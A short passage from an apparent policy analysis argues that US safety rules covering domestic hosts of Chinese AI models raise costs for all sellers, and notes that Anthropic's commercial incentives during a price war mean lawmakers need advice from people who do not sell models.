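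American law can also apply to companies that host Chinese models in the United States, although it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A safety rule that covers those hosts raises costs for both cheap and expensive sellers, so customers can't avoid the rule just by switching sellers. Such a rule is more valuable during a price war, but Anthropic then also has a stronger commercial reason to ask for rules that burden its cheapest competitors, so lawmakers will need advice from people who don't sell models.
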